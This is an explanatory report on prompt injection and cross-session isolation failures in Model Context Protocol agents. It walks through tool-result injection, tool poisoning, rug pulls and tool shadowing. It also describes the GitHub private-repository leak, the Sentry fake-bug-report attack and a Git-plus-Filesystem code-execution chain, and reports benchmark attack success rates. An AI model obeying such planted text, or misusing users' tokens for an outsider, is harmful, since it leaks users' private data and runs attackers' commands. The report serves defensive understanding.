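# Prompt injection and the isolation of tool permissions between sessions in MCP agents

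## Tools, permissions and sessions in an MCP agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a request, chooses an action such as searching a mailbox or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses again until it stops. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to the programs that perform those actions. One security problem with such connections is prompt injection, in which an outsider writes text that the agent later reads and obeys, so that it uses its tools for the outsider and against its user. Another is that the permissions, data or saved state of one conversation can become usable in another. This can happen without an attacker if a program mixes up which conversation a request belongs to. The two problems can also combine when an agent saves an outsider's instruction and reads it back in a later, unrelated conversation.

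Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024 because, as it explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), developers had to build a custom connector for every new data source. In *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, the Japanese trade site @IT explained that n models and m data sources need n × m separate connectors, while a shared protocol brings the number closer to n + m. In December 2025 Anthropic donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation whose members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

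Adoption has been fast by every available count, though most of these counts are of downloads. The MCP project's announcement of its July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) put downloads of its main software libraries at close to half a billion a month. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since raised the figure to more than 700 million, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. Tool calls are a closer measure of actual use. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) puts MCP calls from ChatGPT users in August at 98 times their January level, but this ratio doesn't show how many calls were made. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) also counts more than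 2,500 contributors to the project.

### One request from start to finish

MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent. A server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the component inside the host that connects to one server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example of a host. The editor creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and a second when it connects to a server for local files. A local server, which runs on the user's machine, typically serves one client, while a remote server typically serves many, so mix-ups between users are mostly a problem for remote servers.

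In a hypothetical case, an accountant named Maria asks an agent which March invoices are still unpaid. Her host is connected to her company's file server.

The client has already sent that server a `tools/list` request. The reply gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and adds the descriptions to the model's context, which is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. Doerrfeld (2026), in *7 Steps for Taking an MCP Server to Production*, cites Anthropic's finding that tool definitions alone can take up 50,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) before a conversation begins. Some hosts therefore load descriptions only as the model needs them.

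Given the question and the descriptions, the model writes out a proposed call. It sends nothing over the network itself. The host reads the proposal and decides whether to go ahead, perhaps after asking Maria; Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always have the ability to refuse. The client for the file server then sends a message like this one:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
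  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "invoices/march/0417.txt" }
  }
}
```

A real request also has a `_meta` field with the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The server opens the file, using whatever credential gives it access, and returns the contents. The host adds them to the conversation and runs the model again. The model may then answer Maria or propose another call.

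The message contains a tool name and arguments, but not the model's reason for choosing them. The server cannot look up the reason either, because MCP deliberately keeps the conversation from it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full history, and a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This is good for privacy, but it also means the file server cannot check a call against what Maria asked for.

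### Whose words the model reads

By the time the agent has opened one invoice, its context contains the work of several writers:

| Text in the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions on how the agent should behave | The developer of the host |
| Tool names and descriptions | Whoever built each server |
| The question about March invoices | Maria |
| Earlier replies and proposed calls | The model |
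| The contents of the invoice | The supplier who sent it |

Maria trusts these people to very different degrees, and the supplier may be a stranger, but the model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens. It uses that sequence to compute probabilities for the next token. Before each step, software at the host or the model's provider joins the pieces and inserts markers, which are also tokens, to show where, for instance, the user's message starts or a tool result ends. Developers train models to give the developer's text more weight than a tool result, but this training produces only a tendency. Commands have no separate channel, and no step in the computation prevents the supplier's words from affecting the next tool call. Blocking all influence would not make sense either, because if the invoice is marked "paid on 3 March", the agent should take that into account. MCP does not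 specify how a host should arrange all this, since the protocol covers only the exchange of context and leaves its use to the application.

Prompt injection is related to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and a careless program runs it. Programmers now prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Prompt injection first attracted notice in September 2022, after Riley Goodside posted examples in which a prompt told the language model GPT-3 to translate a passage, but the passage contained a contrary order, which GPT-3 followed. Simon Willison named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), and Hackaday (2022) compared it to SQL injection around the same time.

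Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. In the direct form, the attacker is the person typing, and the target is usually the developer's instructions. The indirect form dates from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). In this form, the attacker has no access to the conversation but places text where an application is likely to retrieve it, and the victim is the user. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. A sidebar in Microsoft's browser let Bing's chat model read the page a user had open, and the model picked up instructions on the page that were invisible to the user. The paper also lists other routes, including public code repositories, emails that an assistant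 processes automatically, and text that a user copies from an attacker's site and pastes into the chat.

They claimed more broadly that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so much that processing untrusted text resembles running a stranger's code. The demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but they are qualitative and don't measure how often the attacks succeed. In an MCP agent, that possibility applies to much of the table above. The supplier's invoice can carry an injection, and so can a tool description, an attack called tool poisoning.

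### Whose authority a call uses

The more an agent is allowed to do, the more harm an injection can do, and what the agent is allowed to do depends on its credentials. For remote servers, MCP uses OAuth, the standard behind most "sign in and allow access" screens on the web. The principal is the user, organisation or service on whose authority a request is made, in this case Maria. The access token is the credential that the client attaches to each request (unrelated to the text tokens above). The token's audience is the server that may accept it, and its scopes are the kinds of action it permits.

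Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how the client gets the token. The client first contacts the file server without one. The server refuses with HTTP error 401 and can name the scope it requires, such as `files:read`. The host opens Maria's browser at an authorisation server, where she signs in and agrees, and the client receives a token that lets it read files on the file server on her behalf. The file server must check that the token was issued for it and reject one meant for the mail server. It must not pass Maria's token on to other services.

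If the agent later tries to change a file, the server should return a 403 error that names the missing scope, `files:write`. The client can then ask Maria for more permission. It requests the old scopes along with the new one so that earlier permissions are not lost. This is sensible because users don't want to keep signing in again, but it also means that a client's authority tends to grow with use.

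Authorisation is optional in MCP. A local server that communicates over standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment instead of using MCP's authorisation scheme. In practice, these are whatever credentials the user or an administrator has configured on that machine.

These checks establish who granted the authority, where it is valid and what kinds of action it covers, but not who wrote the sentence that led to the call. If an invoice contains a planted instruction to open the payroll file and the model follows it, the request reaches the server with Maria's own valid token, the right audience and a sufficient scope. The server cannot distinguish it from a request Maria intended. The `files:read` permission is also much broader than her task requires. A tighter limit, the agent's tool scope, would cover only the tools, arguments and data that this conversation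 may use, such as `read_file` on the March folder. An access token need not express that limit.

### Three meanings of "session"

Discussions of MCP security use "session" to mean at least three different things, and much of the confusion in them comes from switching between these meanings.

An agent session is one bounded run or conversation of an agent, with its own context. Maria's questions about invoices form one session. If she opens a new conversation an hour later to ask about hiring costs, she starts another.

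A protocol session was the connection state between one client and one server. In the version of MCP dated 2025-11-25, a client using HTTP first sent an `initialize` message, and the server replied with an identifier in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header. The client repeated that identifier on every later request, which tied the client to the machine that held its state in memory (Google, 2026). The version of 28 July 2026 removed protocol sessions. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) specifies that a server that has to remember something between calls now returns an explicit identifier, such as a basket ID, and accepts it later as an ordinary tool argument. Such an identifier is called a state handle.

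The final meaning is the period for which a user's authorisation lasts. It begins when Maria agrees in her browser and ends when the permission expires or someone revokes it. Access tokens often expire quickly, but the authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens without asking her again. People commonly call this being "logged in", a phrase they also use for sessions.

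Authorisations, conversations and protocol sessions have different lifetimes. One authorisation will usually serve both of Maria's conversations and next week's. Under the older protocol, a host could run two conversations over one protocol session, or go through several protocol sessions during one conversation if the connection dropped. So neither a valid access token nor an `Mcp-Session-Id` reliably identifies the conversation a request came from, and a server that uses either to identify the conversation will eventually pass material from one conversation to another.

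MCP's *Architecture* requires isolation between servers. For isolation between conversations, this report uses a working definition: one agent session cannot use or alter another's tool scope, data or state unless someone with the right to do so has authorised the sharing. If Maria asks the agent to remember that she reports in euros, it is not a breach for that preference to appear in later conversations. It is a breach if the salary figures from her hiring conversation turn up in a colleague's session. The definition separates sessions, not just users, because it is also a breach if those figures turn up, unasked, in Maria's own conversation about invoices, where a supplier's text may contain instructions that steer the agent into sending them somewhere.

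### Two measures of a defence

Researchers who test defences against prompt injection generally report an attack success rate and a task completion rate. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. If a tester runs 200 attacks and the agent carries out the attacker's request in 30 of them, the rate is 15%. The task completion rate is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finishes correctly, with or without an attack under way. It is easy to improve either rate by worsening the other. For example, an agent that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of zero but can't complete any task that requires a tool.

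A low attack success rate can also mislead when attackers may try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ at 1% and a hundred attempts, that comes to about 63%. Real attempts are seldom independent. A defence that stops one copy of a message may stop all of them, while an attacker who learns from failures succeeds more often than the formula predicts. The results therefore depend heavily on whether the testers used a fixed list of attacks or adaptive ones designed with knowledge of the defence. Both measures also cover only injection. If a programming error makes a server show Maria's salary figures to a colleague, the failure is serious, but the server's attack success rate stays at zero because there was no attack.

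## How untrusted text makes an agent misuse its tools

When an instruction planted in an invoice leads Maria's agent to open the payroll file with her token, the agent is what security engineers call a confused deputy. This is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The classic example is a compiler that has permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites it.

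The compiler's user could supply only a file name, but any text in an agent's context can affect its next tool call. Text from outsiders reaches an MCP agent mostly through tool results and tool descriptions. It can make the agent misuse a different server's tools, or it can exploit a bug in a server built without malicious intent.

### Instructions in what a tool returns

The supplier's invoice in Maria's case shows the simplest route, in which the attacker controls some content that a tool will fetch, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket. The server doesn't have to be malicious. The model reads the text in the middle of a task, after a tool call that the user wanted, and the attacker could then misuse any tool the agent can use in that agent session, including tools on other servers.

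Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack through Sentry, an error-tracking service. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their code for reporting errors, and anyone who copies the key can send Sentry invented errors. Tenet sent errors that contained a command in a section formatted like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to investigate the site's errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server, treated the planted advice as part of the diagnosis and ran the command on the developer's machine. An attacker could then reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. The agent only needed to read from Sentry, because the damage came from its separate permission to run commands locally.

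Tenet counted 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 agents that acted on its planted errors. The exposed organisations were not necessarily compromised, and Tenet's summary doesn't give the number of agents that read an error and ignored it, so a success rate can't be calculated from these counts. Press coverage also gives a success rate of 85%. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes that figure to Tenet's controlled tests on the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but doesn't give the number of trials or separate results for each agent. The figure is missing from Tenet's own summary, so it is a second-hand vendor claim and weak evidence.

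Tenet reported the problem on 3 June 2026. According to The Next Web, Sentry declined to fix it at the root, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter, but Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that it blocks only the specific text from Tenet's proof of concept, so a reworded message would presumably get through. Sentry's position has some merit, because its service accepts error messages from software it doesn't control, and a legitimate error message can contain a command.

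### Instructions in a tool's description

In tool poisoning, the injected text is in a tool's description or other metadata. Whoever built the server, or has since taken it over, controls this text. The host normally loads the description before the user types anything, and the text stays in the context at every later step, even if the model never calls the tool.

A tool with a poisoned description can cause harm without running. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a large set of such attacks, in which a legitimate tool always performs the harmful action. In one example, the description of a fake security-check tool requires the agent to read the user's private login key before any file operation. When the user asks for a new file, the agent first opens the key with the ordinary file-reading tool, so the log contains no call to the malicious tool.

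Injected text that works in a tool result tends to fail in a tool description. Wang and colleagues took injections from InjecAgent, an older test set written for tool results, and put them in descriptions. With the model Qwen3-8b in its reasoning mode, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. They hypothesise that injections work in a tool result because it is the most recent thing the model has read, whereas a bare command in a description is one line among many and nothing prompts the model to act on it. The malicious descriptions that worked added a condition for acting and a plausible reason. If the hypothesis is right, a defence tested only on malicious emails may do much worse against malicious descriptions.

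Checking a description before connecting to a server helps only while the description stays the same. The server supplies the description and can change it later, an attack that security researchers call a rug pull. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to the security company Invariant Labs, which also named tool poisoning. The server's code can also change under the name the user approved. A host could store the approved description and ask the user again when it differs, but this would not catch a server that changes only its code.

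### One server's text and another server's tool

Suppose Maria's host also connects to her company's mail server and to a weather server from a developer she doesn't know. The weather server can't access her mail, but its description can still contain a rule about sending mail, such as one requiring all messages to go through the developer's address. The model reads this rule in the same context as the mail server's genuine description. When Maria asks the agent to write to a colleague, it may call the mail server's tool with the developer's address as the recipient.

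This attack is called tool shadowing. The weather server's developer controls the text, which the model reads from the moment the host connects, and the attack misuses Maria's token for the mail server. MCP forbids servers from seeing into one another, but this doesn't prevent the attack. The weather server doesn't need to see the mail server, because the model's context contains text from both.

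An altered argument is also hard to notice because the mail server receives a well-formed call to the right tool with a valid token, and Maria did ask for an email. Across the models Wang and colleagues tested, attacks that altered an argument of a call the user wanted succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks that made the agent perform an unrelated action succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user's request matched the fake tool's stated purpose, and 26.7% when the fake tool posed as a background process. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble detecting an altered argument because the call itself still fits the request.

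### Arguments that exploit a bug in a server

In the attacks above, every legitimate tool does what its developer intended. Injected text can also exploit familiar bugs in a server by leading the agent to supply an argument that the server handles wrongly. For example, a tool that should read only one folder may accept a path outside it, or a tool may pass its argument to the command line without checking it.

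The outsider's text reaches the model as before, through a tool result or description, but the attack now exploits the server program's own permissions on the machine where it runs. These can be much broader than anything its tools should allow. Before agents, a bug like this in a program on someone's own laptop was often minor, because only the owner could supply the bad argument. When an agent fills in the arguments, a stranger may be able to supply it by sending the owner an email.

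### A public issue and a private repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is the best-known demonstration of an injection in an MCP agent, and the attack worked without a bug or a malicious server. The demonstration concerns GitHub, where programmers keep code in public and private repositories. On a public repository, anyone can open an issue, usually a bug report or a request, and anyone can read the pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code.

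Invariant set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. It connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, through GitHub's official MCP server, then posted an issue containing an injection on the Pacman repository. The user asked the agent only to look at the open issues. When the agent read the injected issue, it pulled information from the private repositories into its context and published it in a pull request on the Pacman repository. The published text included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

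Each kind of call was within the user's rights:

| What the agent did | Why the call was permitted |
|---|---|
| Read the issues on the public repository | The user asked for it, and the issues were public |
| Read the private repositories | They belonged to the user, on whose account the server acts |
| Opened a pull request on the public repository | The user's account may propose changes there |

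Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also stresses that the attack exploited no bug in the server, which could reach the private repositories because it used the user's account. Like the file server in Maria's case, GitHub could check whether the user had access, but not whether the user intended the request.

The user could have stopped the attack, because Claude Desktop by default asks them to confirm individual tool calls. But Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even an attentive user would have had to notice something wrong with a request to read their own repository.

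Invariant published one successful run, using a now-old model and an account it had prepared itself, so the demonstration doesn't show how often such an attack succeeds. Invariant also sells tools against this kind of attack. But the permissions in the table don't depend on the model. A newer model may follow injected instructions less often, but when it follows one, GitHub will still accept the calls.

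A check has to cover more than one call at a time to block this leak without removing access to either repository. Invariant proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. Under that rule, the agent could have read the Pacman issues or worked in a private repository, but not both. The rule also blocks legitimate tasks that span two repositories, such as moving a function from a private project into a public one.

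### What a leak requires

For the salary to reach the attacker, the attacker's words had to get into the agent's context, the agent had to be able to read private information, and it had to be able to send that information where the attacker could see it. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, his comment on Invariant's post, Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" for prompt injection.

Removing any one of the three would have prevented the leak, even if the model had fully followed the injection. If the agent had read only issues written by the user, there would have been no injection. If its token had been limited to public repositories, it would have had no secrets to publish. If it had been unable to write to GitHub or send anything elsewhere, the private text would have stayed in the conversation with the user. An administrator can therefore judge whether such a leak is possible by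 checking the agent's permissions, without having to predict whether the model will be fooled.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent's tools combine untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. A tool that only fetches web pages can also send data, because the address it requests can contain data and the request goes to whoever runs the site. Such a tool may therefore supply both the untrusted text and the way to send data out. A mailbox supplies all three because strangers write to it, it holds private letters and it can send mail. The combination can also be spread across servers. If an administrator approves a database server because it can't send anything, and a web server because it holds nothing private, any agent that uses both has all three.

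Willison's combination also covers only data theft. An attacker who wants to destroy or alter something needs only injected text and one sufficiently powerful tool, not private data or a way to send data out. In the Sentry attack, the agent ran the attacker's command without first having to send anything back. An administrator who uses the three ingredients as a checklist therefore also has to check what the agent could delete, pay for or run.

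### Two servers that are more dangerous together

Flaws in Anthropic's own Git server show how an injection can combine two useful servers to run an attacker's code. The server lets an agent operate Git, the program most software developers use to track versions of their code. In January 2026 the security company Cyata disclosed three flaws in the server. It could turn any folder on the machine into a Git repository. An administrator could restrict it to one repository, but it did not check later calls against that restriction. It also passed some arguments to Git without checking them, so Git could treat supplied text as a command option.

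Cyata combined the Git server with the Filesystem server, another common one, which reads and writes files in folders the user has allowed. A Git repository's settings file can name a program for Git to run when it processes files. An agent with both servers could create a repository with the Git server, write the settings file with the Filesystem server, and then use the Git server to make Git process files and run the program. The attack needed both servers because the Filesystem server could not run anything and the Git server had no general tool for writing the settings. Injected text in a document that the agent read could therefore make the attacker's program run on the user's machine.

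Someone who reviewed only the Filesystem server would have seen it write a text file to a permitted folder. The danger came from what Git does with that file, which neither server's tool list describes.

Unlike the GitHub leak, the Git server's flaws were fixed. By December 2025 the maintainers had removed the tool that created repositories and added the missing checks, so users who update are protected from these particular flaws. The fixes don't address other pairs of servers that may have a similar effect, and the number of pairs to examine grows roughly with the square of the number of servers.

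### How often the attacks succeed

Wang and colleagues built MCPTox, a benchmark that measures how often attacks like these succeed, from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total. For each test case, they added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine list, gave the model an innocent request and recorded which tool call it proposed. They counted an attack as successful only if the model proposed using a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

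The failed attacks are less reassuring than one would expect from the average. Every model explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases. The models mostly ignored the injected text, but in 18.9% of the failed attacks they called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these as failures because the attack was no longer stealthy, even though the agent had still followed the attacker's instruction. The paper also gives a total of 1,348 cases, although its counts for the three kinds of attack add up to 1,497.

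They conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. There is good evidence that reasoning increases vulnerability. All four sizes of Qwen3 did worse with reasoning switched on, and the attack success rate for the 32-billion-parameter version rose from 23.7% to 58.5%. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weak. With reasoning on, the 14-billion version was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion version, the largest, was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

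MCP-SafetyBench, by Zong and colleagues, covers a wider range of attacks. It pairs each of 245 tasks, in areas such as financial analysis and web search, with one of 20 types of attack. The agent works with real MCP servers for up to 20 steps, and automatic checks record separately whether the user's task and the attack succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 29.8% for Qwen3-235B to 48.2% for o4-mini, with GPT-5 at 37.6%. The models completed only 9% to 21% of the users' tasks, partly because nearly half of the attacks were designed to make the task fail.

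The overall rates combine very different threats. The attacks on the host succeeded 81.9% of the time, but Zong and colleagues staged them by altering the host's own processing, for example by rewriting the user's request before the model received it. An attacker who can do that has already broken into the application and doesn't need prompt injection. Among the poisoned descriptions, those that redirected a call to another tool succeeded 70.6% of the time, while the other kinds averaged 19.1%. When Zong and colleagues added a safety warning to the user's request, the average success rate fell from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With the warning, the rate fell by about 21 percentage points for credential theft but rose by about 9 points for attacks that used a tool with a deceptively similar name.

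*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested newer models in the agent OpenClaw, though it did not test MCP as such. The researchers installed OpenClaw on a rented server and gave it live test accounts for email and three chat services, along with a wallet holding a small amount of real cryptocurrency. The attackers' goals included forwarding a summary of private mail, switching off the firewall and transferring the cryptocurrency. A language model judged each run, and where a goal had a visible effect, such as a sent email or a payment, the researchers also checked whether it had happened. Over 169 cases, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6% against Kimi K2.5, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.8% against GLM-5 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

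These totals combine attack routes with very different success rates. In group chats, every attack succeeded with every model. The researchers traced this to OpenClaw's software, which gave messages from any member of a group the same marker as messages from the user, so the models had no reliable way to tell that a stranger was writing. Attacks through links to code repositories also nearly always succeeded, but there were only four of them. The remaining 150 cases used emails, local files and a web page. There the software labelled the text correctly, and the choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6 failed once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 31 times.

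Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence, but only with GPT-5.3-Codex. It combined a filter on incoming text with fixed rules that could block a tool call or hold it for a person's approval. With this defence in place, no attack reached its goal. However, the team had written the rules with these attacks in mind and doesn't claim that the result would hold elsewhere.

It would be a mistake to line up the three sets of results and read a trend from them, because a "success" is a different event in each:

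| Test | Where the attacker's text or change goes | What counts as a success | Lowest and highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Tool descriptions | The model proposes the harmful call | 5.1% and 72.8% |
| Zong and colleagues | Servers, the host or the user's message | An automatic check finds the attack's effect in the record of the run | 29.8% and 48.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Chats, emails, files, a web page and code repositories | The agent achieves the attacker's goal on the test machine or accounts | 10.7% and 29.6% |

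The mix of test cases affects the attack success rate as much as the definition does. In LivePI, 18 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, including all 15 sent through group chats. If Zhao and colleagues had written 50 group-chat cases and all had succeeded, the overall rate would have been 26% instead of 10.7%, with the same model and surrounding software.

The three tests also differ in the models they cover. MCPTox covers systems such as GPT-3.5-turbo, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nothing newer than mid-2025. The newest models in MCP-SafetyBench, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, also date from 2025. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so neither test's rates describe a current agent. LivePI's models were recent in May 2026, but they also have successors. All three tests used attacks prepared in advance, not adaptive ones.

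## Why isolating sessions is a separate problem

On 4 June 2025 Asana, a maker of project-management software, found that a bug in its MCP server's code could show one customer's data to another. This was not prompt injection, since nobody had planted instructions for a model to follow.

A system can be vulnerable to prompt injection without failing to isolate its sessions, and vice versa. An injection causes an unwanted call within a session's own tool scope, while an isolation failure lets a session read or use something that belongs to another. Asana's bug would have exposed the same records even if the model never followed injected instructions, because the model had no part in the error. Even with perfectly isolated sessions, an injected instruction in the supplier's invoice can still make Maria's agent open the payroll file, because her session has permission to open it.

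Prompt injection can work even when session isolation holds. Researchers at the security company Cato demonstrated this against the MCP server of Atlassian, whose software many companies use for support tickets. Willison (2025) summarises the attack in *19th June 2025*. An outsider submits a ticket that contains an injection. When an employee has an agent process the ticket, the agent follows the injection with the employee's privileges, and either copies internal data into the outsider's ticket or alters internal records. Like the GitHub demonstration, this is a proof of concept with no reported success rate. But every step takes place in the employee's session, so isolating that session from others would not have stopped the attack.

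Real cases fill three of the four possible combinations:

| | Sessions stay isolated | Isolation fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The attacker's text steers the agent** | A support ticket makes an agent misuse an employee's access to Atlassian | An attacker uses a stolen `oatpp-mcp` session to send chosen content to someone else's agent |
| **No such text** | Normal operation | Asana's server can show one customer's records to another |

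Normal operation in this sense can still be insecure. The security company Akamai found that the MCP server for Apache Pinot, a database, let anyone who could reach it over the network run queries without signing in. An attacker could do this without misleading a model or using another person's session.

Both failures can make an agent a confused deputy, which may be why people often discuss them together, but they require different checks. When Maria's agent obeys the invoice, the server has identified the right user and file, but Maria doesn't want what the agent requests, so a better check on data ownership won't catch the problem. When Asana's server returned another company's task, the user had made the request but the server chose the wrong data, which a better check on whether requests are genuine wouldn't have caught.

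### Data that crosses without an attacker

Asana released its MCP server on 1 May 2025, and the server seems to have had a bug from the start, according to the security company UpGuard (2025). For about five weeks, the bug may have let people who reached Asana through an AI tool see projects, tasks and other records from other organisations, within limits set by users' permissions. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* adds discussions and uploaded files to the data that could have leaked. Asana took the server offline the day it found the bug. Copies of its status messages in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) show that it described the outage as maintenance the next day and mentioned a bug on 16 June. It also notified customers on 16 June.

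UpGuard found no indication that attackers had used the bug or that anyone had viewed another customer's data, but exposure was still possible. Asana asked customers to review whatever they had obtained through the MCP server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. In SANS's *NewsBites* (2025), a newsletter for security staff, Lee Neely advised them to check AI-generated summaries and answers as well. Cleanup was awkward because an agent may have worked another customer's task into a paragraph about the user's own projects, where nobody would recognise it.

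Asana has said little publicly about the cause. A flaw in MCP's TypeScript software development kit (SDK), a library for building servers, is much better documented. It is a small bookkeeping error that can send data to the wrong person. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), a security advisory from February, describes the flaw, which is also catalogued as CVE-2026-25536 and affects versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3.

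Each MCP request carries a number, such as the `id` of 2 in the message Maria's client sent to the file server. The reply carries the same number so that the client can match the two. Inside the server, an object called a transport records which network connection is waiting for the reply to each number. Some developers used a single transport for all their clients. The SDK's clients count up from 0, so two clients will often use the same number at the same time.

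Suppose Maria's request 2 is for salary figures. Before the server has finished, her colleague Tom sends his own request 2, for the holiday calendar, which overwrites Maria's entry in the transport's record. When the salary figures are ready, the server looks up number 2, finds Tom's connection and sends them there. Tom's client has a pending request with that number, so his agent may well treat the figures as the answer to his question, even though both users have valid tokens and both models have behaved correctly.

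The leak happens only when two clients send requests at about the same time. Servers that create a new transport and server object for each request are safe. According to GitHub, the mistake of sharing these objects between clients was most common in servers that ran without protocol sessions, because a server that kept sessions would normally create a transport for each one. Sharing them is still unsafe in version 1.26.0, but the library now stops with an error when a developer tries it, instead of leaking data silently.

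Other libraries inherited the flaw, including `mcp-handler` from the hosting company Vercel, which accepted the flawed SDK in versions before 1.1.0. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) lists tool results and authentication context among the data that requests from different clients could share. Sharing authentication context is potentially worse than misdirecting a reply, because the server may carry out one user's request with another user's authority.

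### Another user's password in shared memory

Even when every reply reaches the right client, an agent that serves several people can confuse one user with another because of its own notes. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied agents that keep notes from all their users in one shared memory. The experiments used AppWorld, a simulated environment with 99 users who have accounts in apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. They recorded whether another user's password reached the agent's context, whether the agent used it, and whether the other user's account changed as a result.

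With 763 past logins in the shared store, retrieval put another user's password into the agent's context for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, but the agents seldom used these passwords. An agent running a DeepSeek model acted in someone else's account in 0 of 60 runs with one wording of the notes and in 3 of 60 with another. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 0 of 30 runs.

In one test, So and colleagues replaced the user's password for one app with another user's and described it as the current user's own. Seven models each used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed something in it in 4 to 15. Some of these runs looked successful. In one, the DeepSeek agent used another user's saved card to buy the earbuds its user had asked for, and the run passed all nine of AppWorld's checks.

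The team designed this setup to provoke mistakes, so it doesn't show how often they happen in practice. Naming the password's owner in each note cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs, while naming the wrong owner brought much of it back. For this reason, So and colleagues recommend naming owners as a second layer behind access control. A separate store for each user was the only arrangement they compared that kept other people's passwords out of the context entirely.

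A password does little harm until someone uses it, so these agents' restraint helped. But with salary figures, the breach happens as soon as they appear in a colleague's session, whatever the model does next.

### Stolen protocol sessions

An attacker can also break isolation deliberately. In MCP versions up to 2025-11-25, someone who obtained a client's `Mcp-Session-Id` could try to use it to hijack the session. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes two forms of session hijacking. In impersonation, the attacker sends requests with the victim's identifier to a server that wrongly accepts it as proof of identity. In the other form, which adds prompt injection, the attacker uses the identifier to place content among the messages waiting for the victim's client. The client collects this content with the genuine messages, and the victim's agent acts on it.

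This way, the attacker does not need to hide text in an invoice or a web page. The text comes from a server the user has chosen to trust, and it can appear where the model would normally receive a tool's output.

The security company JFrog found a real example in `oatpp-mcp`, which adds MCP to programs built with the web framework Oat++, and described it in *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025). A session identifier should be random so that nobody can guess it, but `oatpp-mcp` used the session's address in the computer's memory. Computers reuse memory addresses, so an attacker could learn identifiers that the server would later assign to other people. In JFrog's demonstration, a user asked Claude to find a package for image processing. The attacker made the server send a different package name to the user's session, and Claude presented it instead of the genuine answer.

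In this demonstration, Claude passed on a false answer rather than obeying a planted command. This stretches the usual meaning of prompt injection, although the same route could deliver a command. The attack works only if the server uses an older method of sending messages over HTTP and the attacker can reach that server over the network. Clients can reject replies that don't match a pending request, but JFrog warns that this defence is weak when requests are numbered sequentially. JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025) rates the flaw as medium severity, 6.8 out of 10.

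Random session identifiers prevent guessing, but an attacker may still find one in a log file or by watching network traffic. The Model Context Protocol therefore forbids servers to use sessions for authentication and recommends that they store each session identifier with the user's ID, which the server takes from the access token. If an attacker sends one user's session identifier with another user's token, the user IDs don't match and the server can refuse the request.

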